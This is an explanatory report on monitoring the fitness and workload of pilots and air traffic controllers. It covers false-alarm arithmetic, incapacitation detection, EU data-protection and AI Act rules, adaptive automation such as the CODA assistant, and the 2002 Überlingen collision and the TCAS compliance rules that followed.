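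Amazu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Braarud and colleagues, who classified workload from speech, alarms and use of the controls. Accuracy was 61% with crew data and averaged 72% with models for a single operator. Personal models may well do better, but training them requires examples of the same person in both normal and impaired states, which nobody can collect for a pilot having a stroke.

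#### A plan for monitoring controllers

*Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing monitors for controllers in four phases, starting with a computer game, then moving to a simulator of the job's core tasks, a full simulator, and finally live work. Volunteers are easier to recruit for a game, and developers can remove sensors that add nothing before asking controllers to wear them.

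The paper describes a method but reports no accuracy results. Its approach would limit the consequences of early mistakes, but a sensor that seems useless when tested on volunteers playing a game might detect fatigue in controllers on night shifts. Developers should therefore be slow to discard sensors they haven't tested on working controllers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor will give mostly false alarms if the state it detects is rare. Suppose an operator is unfit in 1 of every 1,000 windows. The monitor detects 95% of these (its sensitivity) and gives a false alarm in 2% of the windows when the operator is fit. These invented rates give the following results for 100,000 windows.

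| Operator | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Fit | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are true. If p is the share of windows in which the operator is unfit, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

With separate 30-second windows, the monitor would give about 19 false alarms on an eight-hour flight, and the crew would soon ignore it. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid.

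An alarm raises the probability that the pilot is unfit from 0.1% to 4.5%. That justifies asking whether the pilot is all right, but not diverting the flight.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. The monitor could instead sound the alarm only after three positive windows in a row. If the errors were independent and the operator's state stayed the same, about 99% of alarms would be true, and the monitor would detect 86% of cases. But this adds a minute to the delay, and the errors usually aren't independent; for example, sunglasses that spoil one window will probably spoil the next two.

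The rarity of drowsiness also distorts confidence scores. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of drowsy and alert recordings because it needs many examples of both. A score of 0.8 may be correct for the training data, but if only 1 window in 1,000 is drowsy in service, the same evidence gives about a 0.4% probability of drowsiness. Designers can correct for this if they know how common drowsiness is in the job, but they often don't know.

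### Detecting an incapacitated pilot

Incapacitation can be total or partial, and obvious or subtle. A pilot who has a seizure clearly cannot fly, but one who is short of oxygen may still talk and press buttons while making poor decisions, and may not notice anything wrong. Detecting incapacitation matters most in extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), the proposal to leave one pilot at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rests.

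Airlines currently rely on the other pilot to notice when a pilot is incapacitated. Crews learn to suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond properly to something they say. In a 1971 simulator study that Roelen and colleagues describe, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, averaging a minute and a half. A monitor for a lone pilot could therefore match a colleague without being instant, but it would have to detect poor judgement as well as the loss of a pulse.

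#### How often it happens

Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated vary widely. Roelen and colleagues cite up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, though they give the rate per ten million hours in their conclusion, apparently by mistake. They also surveyed European pilots and analysed 6,300 responses. On average, the pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in 10,000 flight hours, and from a subtly incapacitated one about once in 1,667.

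The survey's rate for total incapacitation is more than 200 times the medical rate. The survey relied on the memories of pilots who chose to respond, and many of them counted fatigue as incapacitation. Fatigue was the type they mentioned most, in 39% of the answers that named a type, compared with 28% for stomach illness. The survey is better evidence of what pilots worry about than of exact rates, but it suggests that a monitor should detect severe fatigue as well as heart attacks.

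The share of incapacitations a monitor must detect depends heavily on which rate is used. Roelen and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", which means it may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this limit applies to the chance that a pilot becomes incapacitated and the monitor misses it, a monitor that never detected anything would meet the limit at the medical rate. At the survey's rates, a monitor would have to catch 90% of total incapacitations or about 98% of subtle ones.

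Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, say that sudden loss of consciousness in a lone pilot might be a catastrophic failure. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. If regulators applied that limit to every missed medical incapacitation, the monitor could miss only about 1 in 450, even at the low medical rate. Regulators therefore need to settle the classification and the incapacitation rate before they can define reliable detection.

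False alarms would be a problem even with a very sensitive monitor. If medical incapacitation occurs 0.45 times per million hours, the hypothetical monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would produce more than five million false alarms for every incapacitation.

#### What is available now

Some aircraft already monitor what pilots do. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks the use of cockpit switches and the radio, and displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" after a set time without activity. In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar device that would sound an alarm if the pilot did nothing for another minute. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably, and that monitors might also have to track eye movements. Garmin's Autoland can divert and land certain smaller aircraft automatically when the pilot stops interacting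 with them.

A prompt helps distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who has had nothing to do. It is less useful for subtle incapacitation, because a confused or very tired pilot may still press the button. Train drivers have long used a "dead man's switch", which stops the train if they don't operate it, and some drivers operate it automatically without being alert. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, a foot pedal of this kind stayed pressed although the driver was incapacitated.

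Physiological monitors aren't ready to fill this gap. Hospitals use many of the same sensors, but on patients who lie fairly still with staff nearby. Roelen and colleagues found no single measurement that reliably detects every kind of incapacitation, and recommend combining vital signs with pilot activity. Simons and colleagues conclude that suitable sensors and algorithms are either unavailable or not reliable enough. Ries Simons co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently confirm each other. Developers who disagree would still need to show results from realistic flights, including the false alarms.

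### Consent, discipline and the law

Operators have reason to worry about who sees this information. Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge the fear that employers will use monitoring to evaluate and remove staff. Pilots already hide illness for similar reasons. Roelen and colleagues say medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots fear losing their licences. If a drowsiness alarm could lead to discipline, pilots would have reason to defeat the camera or avoid reporting that they were tired.

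Disciplining operators over a single alarm could also be badly unfair. With the hypothetical monitor, a manager who treated each alarm as proof of unfitness would be wrong about 21 times out of 22. Under safer arrangements, operators could see their own data, and employers would delete recordings quickly and keep them out of personnel files. Employers and unions would have to agree beforehand on any exceptions, such as after a serious accident.

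Roelen and colleagues argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and medical confidentiality laws allow the use of individual medical data only for treatment or approved research, and so may prevent monitoring of vital signs altogether. This reading of the GDPR is too narrow, because the regulation also has exceptions for explicit consent, occupational medicine and some duties under employment law, though national law may be stricter. Consent is a weak basis at work, however, because it must be freely given and a pilot might lose assignments by refusing.

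Conklin and colleagues want to avoid body sensors by estimating a submarine operator's workload from data the vessel already records. Their proposed rules rate workload as high if, for example, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. They describe the link between such data and human performance as an untested hypothesis. The method measures the demands of the job, so a rested operator and an exhausted one would get the same score. They say the method needs no consent, but in the EU, a score linked to an identifiable operator would probably still count as personal data.

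Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that warns of drowsiness is therefore outside the ban, but using the same camera to judge whether a controller is angry or bored with the job could violate it.

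Stress is harder to classify because it involves both the body and the emotions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work from the safety exception, though a developer might argue that detecting acute stress in a controller qualifies because it prevents accidents. The purpose matters as well as the sensor, so a company that collects stress data for safety cannot assume it may also use them to compare employees.

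Interaction logs can raise legal problems even though they contain no heart-rate or facial data. The AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. A tool that used alarm logs to rate operators could fall into this category, although the duties for such systems do not apply yet. Data protection law already applies to the logs if they identify the operators.

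## Letting operator state change who does what

Software that estimates a controller's workload could use the estimate to time its advice, and could also take over some of the work. Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work during operation, for example by starting to handle routine tasks as traffic builds up. With adaptable automation, the controller makes the change, perhaps by pressing a button to hand those tasks over. In a hybrid design, either the controller or the software can start the change within agreed limits.

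Software can take over a task without taking over decision authority. Suppose an aircraft needs a new transponder code, the four-digit number that identifies it on radar. If software handles the change but the controller can stop it or take the job back, the controller still has authority, which would move to the software only if it could go ahead against the controller's wishes. Developers of adaptive systems usually promise to move only tasks, but that promise is harder to keep when a task passes to the machine because nobody objected in time.

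### The argument for adapting

Reassigning tasks according to an operator's state makes sense only if software can detect overload early enough, the reassignment relieves the overload, and adjusting to it takes the operator less effort than it saves.

#### Detecting overload in time

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested the idea in *Adaptive automation triggered by EEG-based mental workload index* (2016). Twelve student controllers handled simulated traffic at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, with and without automated support. Software estimated their workload from EEG and switched the support on when the estimate crossed a threshold. The support came on mostly during the demanding periods, and it reduced workload.

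This shows that a brain signal can trigger help at roughly the right moments, but the signal may not have been necessary. A count of the aircraft in the sector might have triggered the same help at about the same times. An experiment could settle this by adding a condition in which the aircraft count alone turned the support on.

Help can also arrive too late. If software needs 30 seconds of data to estimate the controller's workload, waits another 30 to be sure that the overload is lasting, and then gives the controller ten seconds to object, help arrives after 70 seconds, when a two-minute burst of traffic is more than half over. Developers can try to forecast the overload instead, but then the help depends on the forecast being right.

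#### Relieving the overload

A controller struggling with two converging aircraft gains a few seconds if software handles a transponder code, but still has to keep the aircraft apart. Software can give more relief by taking over more demanding work, but its mistakes in that work can also do more harm.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) went further in LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. The project's Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) does selected control tasks itself and coordinates with a human controller on how to divide the work. According to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DLR reported that these human-AI teams handled up to 25% more traffic in simulation than the current maximum for a sector.

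The figure is promising but hard to interpret. "Up to" describes the best result, and the article gives neither the number of controllers nor the typical gain. It also doesn't compare the teams with controllers working alone above the same limit. Sector limits normally leave some margin, so an unaided controller might also exceed them for a while. The article doesn't mention measuring the controllers' mental state either, so the result is better evidence for sharing work with a machine than for using a body signal to decide when to share it.

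A capacity gain can also cancel the reduction in workload. If managers respond to DIRC by sending 25% more aircraft into the sector, the controller is as busy as before and has more traffic than one person is supposed to handle alone.

#### Saving more effort than the change costs

Handing over a task creates new work. The controller has to notice the proposal, judge it, check now and then that the software is doing the job, and sometimes take the job back. The saving is therefore

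net saving = task time − (time to judge the proposal + time to monitor + chance of taking the task back × time to recover).

Suppose a routine task takes 15 seconds. Judging the proposal to hand it over takes four seconds, and one later glance takes three. The controller takes back one task in ten and needs 20 seconds each time to do so, which averages two seconds per task. The handover therefore saves six seconds, but it saves nothing if the controller glances at the task three times instead of once. These invented numbers show why developers should not start with the shortest tasks. Workload can also stay raised for a while after a task passes between person and machine, which further reduces the benefit.

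The display also affects how well operators work with adaptive automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did several computer tasks at once while software modelled their workload and automated some of the work. In half of the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This extra information raised the aviators' workload, made them worse at monitoring the system and reduced their understanding of the situation.

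Pilots in the LOKI project, by contrast, wanted to know why their aid recommended something and what its limitations were, Military Aerospace reports. The aid, DLR's Intelligent Pilot Assistance System, suggests alternative routes and diversion airports. The two findings are compatible if pilots need reasons when they choose an airport but don't need continuous explanations during a routine task. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing the information only on demand or in particular phases of flight.

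### How CODA divides the work

The most detailed recent design is the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA) for en-route controllers, the subject of a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that funded it, originally described an assistant that could raise the level of automation, switch on more tools or ask for a sector to be split. Splitting a sector relieves overload by giving part of the traffic to another controller rather than shifting work to automation.

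The design that followed focuses on reassigning tasks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | The controller keeps the task |
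| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task and allows a short time for a veto | CODA gets the task |

CODA has three modes because more would be hard to track, and an on-off switch could not distinguish a recommendation from an action. It is a hybrid because it can start a change, but the controller can reject the change, reclaim a task or return to Manual.

#### Tasks that stay with the controller

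CODA may never take over the job of keeping aircraft apart. That rules out detecting and resolving conflicts, handling emergencies, and giving any heading, level, speed or holding instruction to separate or queue aircraft. CODA also may not take over tasks for either flight in a suspected conflict.

Automation can help with transponder codes, standard arrival routes, routine information such as weather, and preparations for passing a flight to the next sector. A speed change may be eligible if its purpose is to smooth the flow of traffic, but not if it is to keep two aircraft apart. The task also has to be limited in time and consequence, visible to the controller, and reversible.

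Even an ordinary task can be unsuitable for reasons the software cannot detect. A controller may be delaying an instruction on purpose, to keep a sequence of aircraft flexible or because the radio is congested. The software could classify this as an overdue task and a reason to help.

In the prototype, "taking" a task means moving it to CODA's side of the display and marking it as the assistant's responsibility. Veyrié and colleagues stress that this does not authorise CODA to issue separation-related clearances or speak freely to pilots. These restrictions make the design safer, but they also limit how much it can relieve controllers, because what occupies them in a crisis is mostly work that CODA may not do.

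#### The three indices

CODA sets its mode using three indices. The traffic index, T, reflects the number of aircraft and how complicated their paths are. The task-load index, L, reflects pending and recent tasks recorded in the logs of the controller's workstation. The mental-state index, M, combines estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and alertness from body signals and behaviour. A high M means the controller seems to need support.

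Each index can be low (1), medium (2) or high (3). CODA uses its current value, X_c, and a short-range forecast, X_p, to calculate

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p.

The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. The overall score, S, is the largest of S_T, S_L and S_M, because averaging them would let two normal readings hide an alarming one.

CODA moves from Manual to Proactive-Light when S has stayed at or above a threshold for a minimum time, called the dwell time. Proactive-Strong has a higher threshold. CODA uses separate thresholds for moving back down and normally waits at least as long before reducing its help as before increasing it.

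Separate thresholds for moving up and down keep the mode from repeatedly switching back and forth. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for now and 0.4 for the forecast. An index that is high now with a medium forecast scores 2.6, and one that is medium now with a high forecast scores 2.4. If a single threshold of 2.5 applied in both directions, small changes in traffic could repeatedly switch the mode. With a threshold of 2.5 for moving up and 2.0 for moving down, CODA would not switch back when the score fell to 2.4. These thresholds are invented. Veyrié and colleagues leave the real values open and say they should suit each sector's practices.

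#### When the mental-state estimate fails

Each mental-state estimate comes with a confidence score. If the estimate is missing or the score is too low, CODA must use only traffic and task load, and it is not allowed to enter Proactive-Strong. This precaution is sensible because the signals can easily be wrong.

The paper's rules conflict on what CODA should do when the estimate becomes unavailable. One passage allows either Proactive-Light or Manual, depending on the safety policy, and in an example CODA still recommends help. But the rule for leaving Proactive-Light switches CODA to Manual. If an electrode slipped during a traffic peak, the controller would stop getting even offers of help, although the traffic data behind those offers were still good. Software that kept checking the rules for entering and leaving Proactive-Light might then return to it because traffic was high, and leave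 again because the estimate was still missing.

Staying in Proactive-Light would be better, because the controller has to approve each transfer anyway and losing a body signal is no reason to distrust the aircraft count.

### Acting on mental state alone

Consider a controller on a quiet night shift. Traffic and task load are both at 1, now and in the forecast, while mental state is at 3 in both. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are

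S_T = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

S_L = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

S_M = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.

The overall score is 3, the highest possible. If confidence in the estimate is adequate and the dwell times have passed, CODA will move to Proactive-Light and then to Proactive-Strong. It will then start taking tasks from an operator who has very few.

The explanatory table in the same paper describes a different policy, in which a high mental-state index can support more automation when traffic or task load also indicates demand. The formula has no such condition, so it could increase automation for a drowsy controller who has little to do. The controller would keep responsibility for separation, because the ban on automation taking safety-critical tasks still applies, but the help would probably be the wrong kind. The controller may need a break or a colleague, and removing the few remaining tasks could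 make the drowsiness worse.

The formula can also go wrong when traffic is heavy but the controller is coping well. If traffic is at 3 and a reliable estimate puts mental state at 1, the overall score is again 3. The rule for entering Proactive-Strong requires a reliable mental-state estimate but does not require it to show any need for help, so CODA could take over some of the controller's tasks without being asked.

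Three indices, two time points and three levels give 729 possible combinations. If the threshold for Proactive-Strong were 2.5, 386 of them would reach it, including 98 in which only the mental-state score was that high. The combinations would not all occur equally often, so these counts don't predict how often CODA would step in. But there are few enough combinations that a designer can check every one before simulator trials begin.

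A simple correction would be to require both kinds of evidence for Proactive-Strong:

max(S_T, S_L) ≥ demand threshold, and S_M ≥ mental-state threshold.

With both thresholds at 2.5, the number of combinations falls from 386 to 64, and neither of the two controllers above would lose tasks without approving the change.

Requiring both means the software can miss a controller who is overloaded by something the traffic and task indices don't measure, such as a pilot who keeps misunderstanding instructions. Mental state might then be the only warning, so a designer shouldn't ignore a high M in light traffic, but should limit the response to a question or an offer. An overloaded controller can accept the offer, but if the controller is drowsy, it's better to suggest a break or alert a supervisor. The software therefore has to distinguish drowsiness from overload instead of merging them into one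 number.

CODA's developers already have two ways to find such cases. They used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to turn the 729 combinations into a few readable rules. They also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and experienced controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation. If these judgements differ from the formula's results, that would be a good reason to change the formula before a trial.

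### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops at ENAC between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight ENAC instructors with more than 15 years' experience as controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. They looked at sketches and prototypes and said what they would accept. Nobody measured whether the design improved their work, so the paper is evidence only about requirements.

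The veto window in the prototype was five seconds. Controllers called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to reclaim a task at any time until CODA had started on it. The developers accepted both points. They proposed a longer or adjustable window and a defined moment after which the controller would have to correct the action by normal procedures.

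Controllers also wanted notice of a mode change. They plan several minutes ahead and asked for a display covering the next five or six minutes, because they found three uncomfortable. This is harder to provide than a longer veto period, because an assistant that changes mode when someone's heart rate suddenly jumps cannot give five minutes' warning, though one that responds to a traffic forecast often can.

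Controllers were wary of seeing too much information about themselves, since constant updates could distract them or make them watch their own scores. They thought a plain fatigue warning would be enough, with details available on request. One suggestion was that the system should alert a supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired.

The participants also wanted CODA's actions shown on the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything it had changed, so that they would not have to watch a separate display. They warned that they would not use an assistant they had to check constantly. They recommended using it in moderation, so that controllers would keep their skills, and demonstrating it in five to ten minutes of heavy traffic before anyone relied on it.

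The demands about the veto window and the preview came from the last workshop, which had only two controllers. Their objections are good reasons to change a prototype, but 10 or 15 seconds has not been shown to be safe and is only a starting point for testing.

### The preliminary trial in Madrid

Four controllers tried a CODA prototype in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025 (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). They handled realistic simulated traffic and spoke to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sharp peaks in a third.

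The prototype moved whole flights, rather than individual tasks, between the controller and an AI assistant. Yellow circles marked the flights the AI was managing. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, CODA assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back. The team chose this simpler arrangement because of technical constraints, so the trial did not test the detailed task rules that Veyrié and colleagues describe.

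Bonelli reports less stress and fatigue, better vigilance and situation awareness, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes to controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. If so, checking the AI took up much of the effort it saved, as in the invented 15-second task.

Four people are too few to settle the question. The trial could have missed a real reduction in workload, and the improvements could partly reflect the habits of one or two controllers. The trial also found no measurable gain in the number of aircraft handled, although the project team still expects CODA to increase capacity.

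The CODA project's notice about its final validation report is more favorable, claiming improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. The notice covers a workshop, a smaller simulation and the Madrid exercise, which might explain the difference. Without a breakdown by exercise, the finding of no significant change is safer to use.

Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. Bonelli reports that real-time EEG monitoring assessed all the states reliably. Designers therefore have to weigh the more dependable real-time estimate against the several minutes' notice that controllers want, which only a forecast can give.

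A larger trial should separate the effects of the system's parts. One group could receive help based on traffic and task load, a second based on those indices plus mental state measured with electrodes, and a third whenever they asked for it. If the second group did no better than the first, air traffic service providers could omit the electrodes.

### Directing attention instead of moving tasks

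Eye tracking can trigger a smaller intervention that leaves all the work with the person. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, had 25 students with military backgrounds protect a simulated convoy. Each student was mission commander over three computer-simulated drone operators, and an eye tracker monitored where the student looked on the main map display.

The software gave a cue only if the student had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. The cue was a message, a colour change or a blinking part of the display. Each student completed one trial with these cues and one without. Twice in each trial the researchers called the student away to another task, then brought them back to make a decision.

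Half of the 100-point performance score came from the convoy's remaining health. Students scored significantly higher with the cues overall, but the gain appeared only among those who did the trial without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues work. Suppose the cues add five points and practice from the first trial adds five points to the second. Students who get the cues second improve by ten points, while those who get them first score the same in both trials because the gain from practice offsets the loss of the cues. The average difference between trials with and without cues is five points, which is the true effect of the cues. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the split result suggests, provided practice helps both groups equally. It would not if students learned from the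 cues in the first trial where to look in the second. Jei and colleagues recommend an experiment with separate groups for this reason.

The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption. Most students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it could also mean that the students would have missed a cue that mattered.

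Gaze is easier to act on than an estimate of mental state, because the software only has to detect that nobody has looked at the change. This still misses some failures, since a person can look without understanding. If a signal is doubtful, designers should use it to cue the operator rather than to transfer a task, because an unnecessary cue wastes a glance, while an unnecessary transfer can leave two parties each thinking that the other is handling the task.

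### Whether silence is consent

A veto window adds to the operator's work when they may already be overloaded. CODA is supposed to enter Proactive-Strong when the controller has little spare capacity, yet the controller then has to notice the announcement, work out whether the transfer is safe and object within seconds. If they really are overloaded, their silence may mean only that they were busy. A controller wrongly judged to be overloaded may well be able to veto the transfer, but didn't need the help.

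The system's logs could easily mislead a reviewer about this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed transfers are unwanted, and that controllers veto every unwanted one they notice in time. In quiet periods they notice 95% of them, so they veto 19 and one goes through. When overloaded they notice 40%, so they veto eight and 12 go through. The veto rate falls from 19% to 8% of proposals, which looks like growing trust in the assistant even though 12 times as many unwanted transfers are going through.

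Asking for approval avoids this, because the task stays where it is if the controller doesn't respond. But an overloaded controller may not answer, and so get no help when they need it most. Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds. For a routine transponder code, an unwanted transfer does little harm and can be reversed, so a veto may be reasonable. Approval is safer for coordination with the next sector, because the controller may be halfway through a negotiation that the software can't follow.

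The Army experiment gives some support to letting the operator choose. Aviators who handed tasks over voluntarily understood the situation better during the handover than those who were forced to by the software, and their trust matched the automation better. They also spent less effort monitoring the tasks they had handed over. Vogl and colleagues recommend automation "by consent" as the default. But the experiment compared voluntary with forced handovers, and a transfer that the operator can veto lies somewhere between them. It also used abstract computer tasks, which carry none of the consequences of missing a call from an aircraft.

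Defenders of the veto could answer that controllers consent beforehand. A controller might agree at the start of a shift that CODA can take transponder codes and routine weather messages whenever traffic passes a certain level. The announcement during the peak would then be a reminder, and the veto would allow exceptions. This is a much better argument than treating five seconds of silence as agreement. It depends on whether controllers have a real choice about which tasks to hand over, know what the assistant does with them, and can change their choice later without having to justify it to a manager.

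Agreeing in advance also reduces the need to measure the controller's mental state. If the controller has already chosen which tasks to hand over and at what traffic level, the aircraft count is enough to trigger the transfer. A mental-state estimate could still prompt CODA to offer the transfer earlier, while the controller has time to refuse. CODA should wait for approval before taking over any other task, and its developers should test how often overloaded controllers fail to give it.

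## When a machine takes control or hands it back

An assistant such as CODA can wait for approval before changing a transponder code because the change can still be made a minute later. When two airliners are 35 seconds from a collision, there is no time to wait, so someone must have decided beforehand which choice takes effect if the person and the machine disagree.

### Rules for a disagreement

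The simplest rule is that the person always prevails, as when a traffic manager declines a suggested reroute. Another rule lets the machine prevail in a small set of situations that designers specify in advance, as with a reactor's protection system. A third lets the machine act unless someone stops it, as with an autopilot that lands the aircraft but disengages if a pilot presses a button.

| Rule | Defensible when | Dangerous when |
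|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | There is time to judge, and the person may know something the machine doesn't | The person has only seconds, or is unconscious |
| The machine prevails in a narrow envelope | People are too slow, the trigger is reliable, and an unnecessary action does little harm | A faulty sensor can trigger an action that is itself dangerous |
| The machine acts unless stopped | The person may be unable to respond, but an alert person could cancel in time | The person can't tell what the machine is doing, or can't stop it |

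These conditions trade off against one another. Suppose a machine detects a danger that is real with probability q. If it is real, the machine prevents the accident with probability m, and a person left to decide alone prevents it with probability h. If an accident does harm H and an unnecessary intervention does harm C, letting the machine act is better when

q(m − h)H > (1 − q)C.

This assumes that the person would never intervene unnecessarily. In an invented example, q is 50% and m is 95%. With two seconds left, a person might succeed 30% of the time, so the machine should act if an unnecessary intervention would do at most 65% as much harm as the accident. With ten minutes left, the person might succeed 94% of the time, so the machine should act only if an unnecessary intervention would do at most 1% as much harm.

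Being able to undo an action reduces C. C increases when the person knows something the machine doesn't. For example, a pilot who is flying low on purpose knows that many of the "dangers" the machine detects aren't real.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing freighter with two pilots collided at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system whose alarms pilots must answer in about five seconds. It first calls out "traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft get advisories, the two systems coordinate them so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

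*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the night. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technical work had disabled his direct phone lines and left the radar in a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, though he did not know the alert was off. By 21:30 (UTC) both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on converging tracks, and he was soon busy with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. From about 21:33 the Tupolev's crew were discussing an aircraft on their TCAS display. At 21:33:24 a controller in Karlsruhe received an alarm and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

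| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the climb command; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
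| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, then describes the Boeing as on the right when it is on the left | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot objects again | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

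The controller thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. He also could not know which aircraft TCAS would send down. It sent the Boeing down because that aircraft was about 50 feet lower. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together.

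Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The instructor was in command, and the copilot who objected had no official function on that flight. The pilots and the navigator had taken an approved TCAS course that included no simulator practice. A controller had urgently told the crew to descend because of traffic, and the aircraft was already starting down when TCAS commanded a climb. The BFU accepted that the decision to descend could seem correct to the instructor.

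His manuals didn't settle the matter either. One passage prohibited manoeuvring against a resolution advisory, while others described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their "best judgement and full authority". Training objectives from 1997 made it clearer that pilots who receive conflicting instructions should follow the advisory, as ICAO (2002), the UN's aviation agency, noted in a letter to its member states.

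### One rule instead of two judgements

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). The version in British law, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path.

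Two crews can each make a reasonable judgement and still collide, because the safe manoeuvre for one aircraft depends on what the other does. Suppose one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend, and each independently follows its advisory with probability c and otherwise does the opposite. The aircraft then move in the same direction with probability 2c(1 − c), which is 18% if each crew complies 90% of the time and about 2% if each complies 99% of the time. The probability would also be zero if every crew always did the opposite of its advisory, so much of the benefit comes from everyone using the same rule.

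Pilots also have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

A bulletin by EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes an encounter that went better. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb immediately while their TCAS issued a "descend" advisory. They followed TCAS, the crew of the other aircraft followed their "climb" advisory, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

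The rule has exceptions for things TCAS can't take into account. Under the amended ICAO procedures, warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground take precedence. Seeing another aircraft is a weaker reason to disobey, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong one, particularly at night.

#### How often pilots comply

Two decades after Überlingen, compliance is still poor by strict standards. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. By a strict measure, crews were following 37.9% of them after eight seconds and 55.1% after twelve. The eight-second test is harsh, because a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and so narrowly fails.

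A second method, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration, puts full compliance at 55.0% after eight seconds and 53.7% after twelve. Another 31.4% were moving the right way after eight seconds, but too weakly. Full compliance was lowest for instructions to climb or descend, at no more than 33% by either method. By the more lenient method, about 5% of crews given those instructions went the opposite way, as the Tupolev did.

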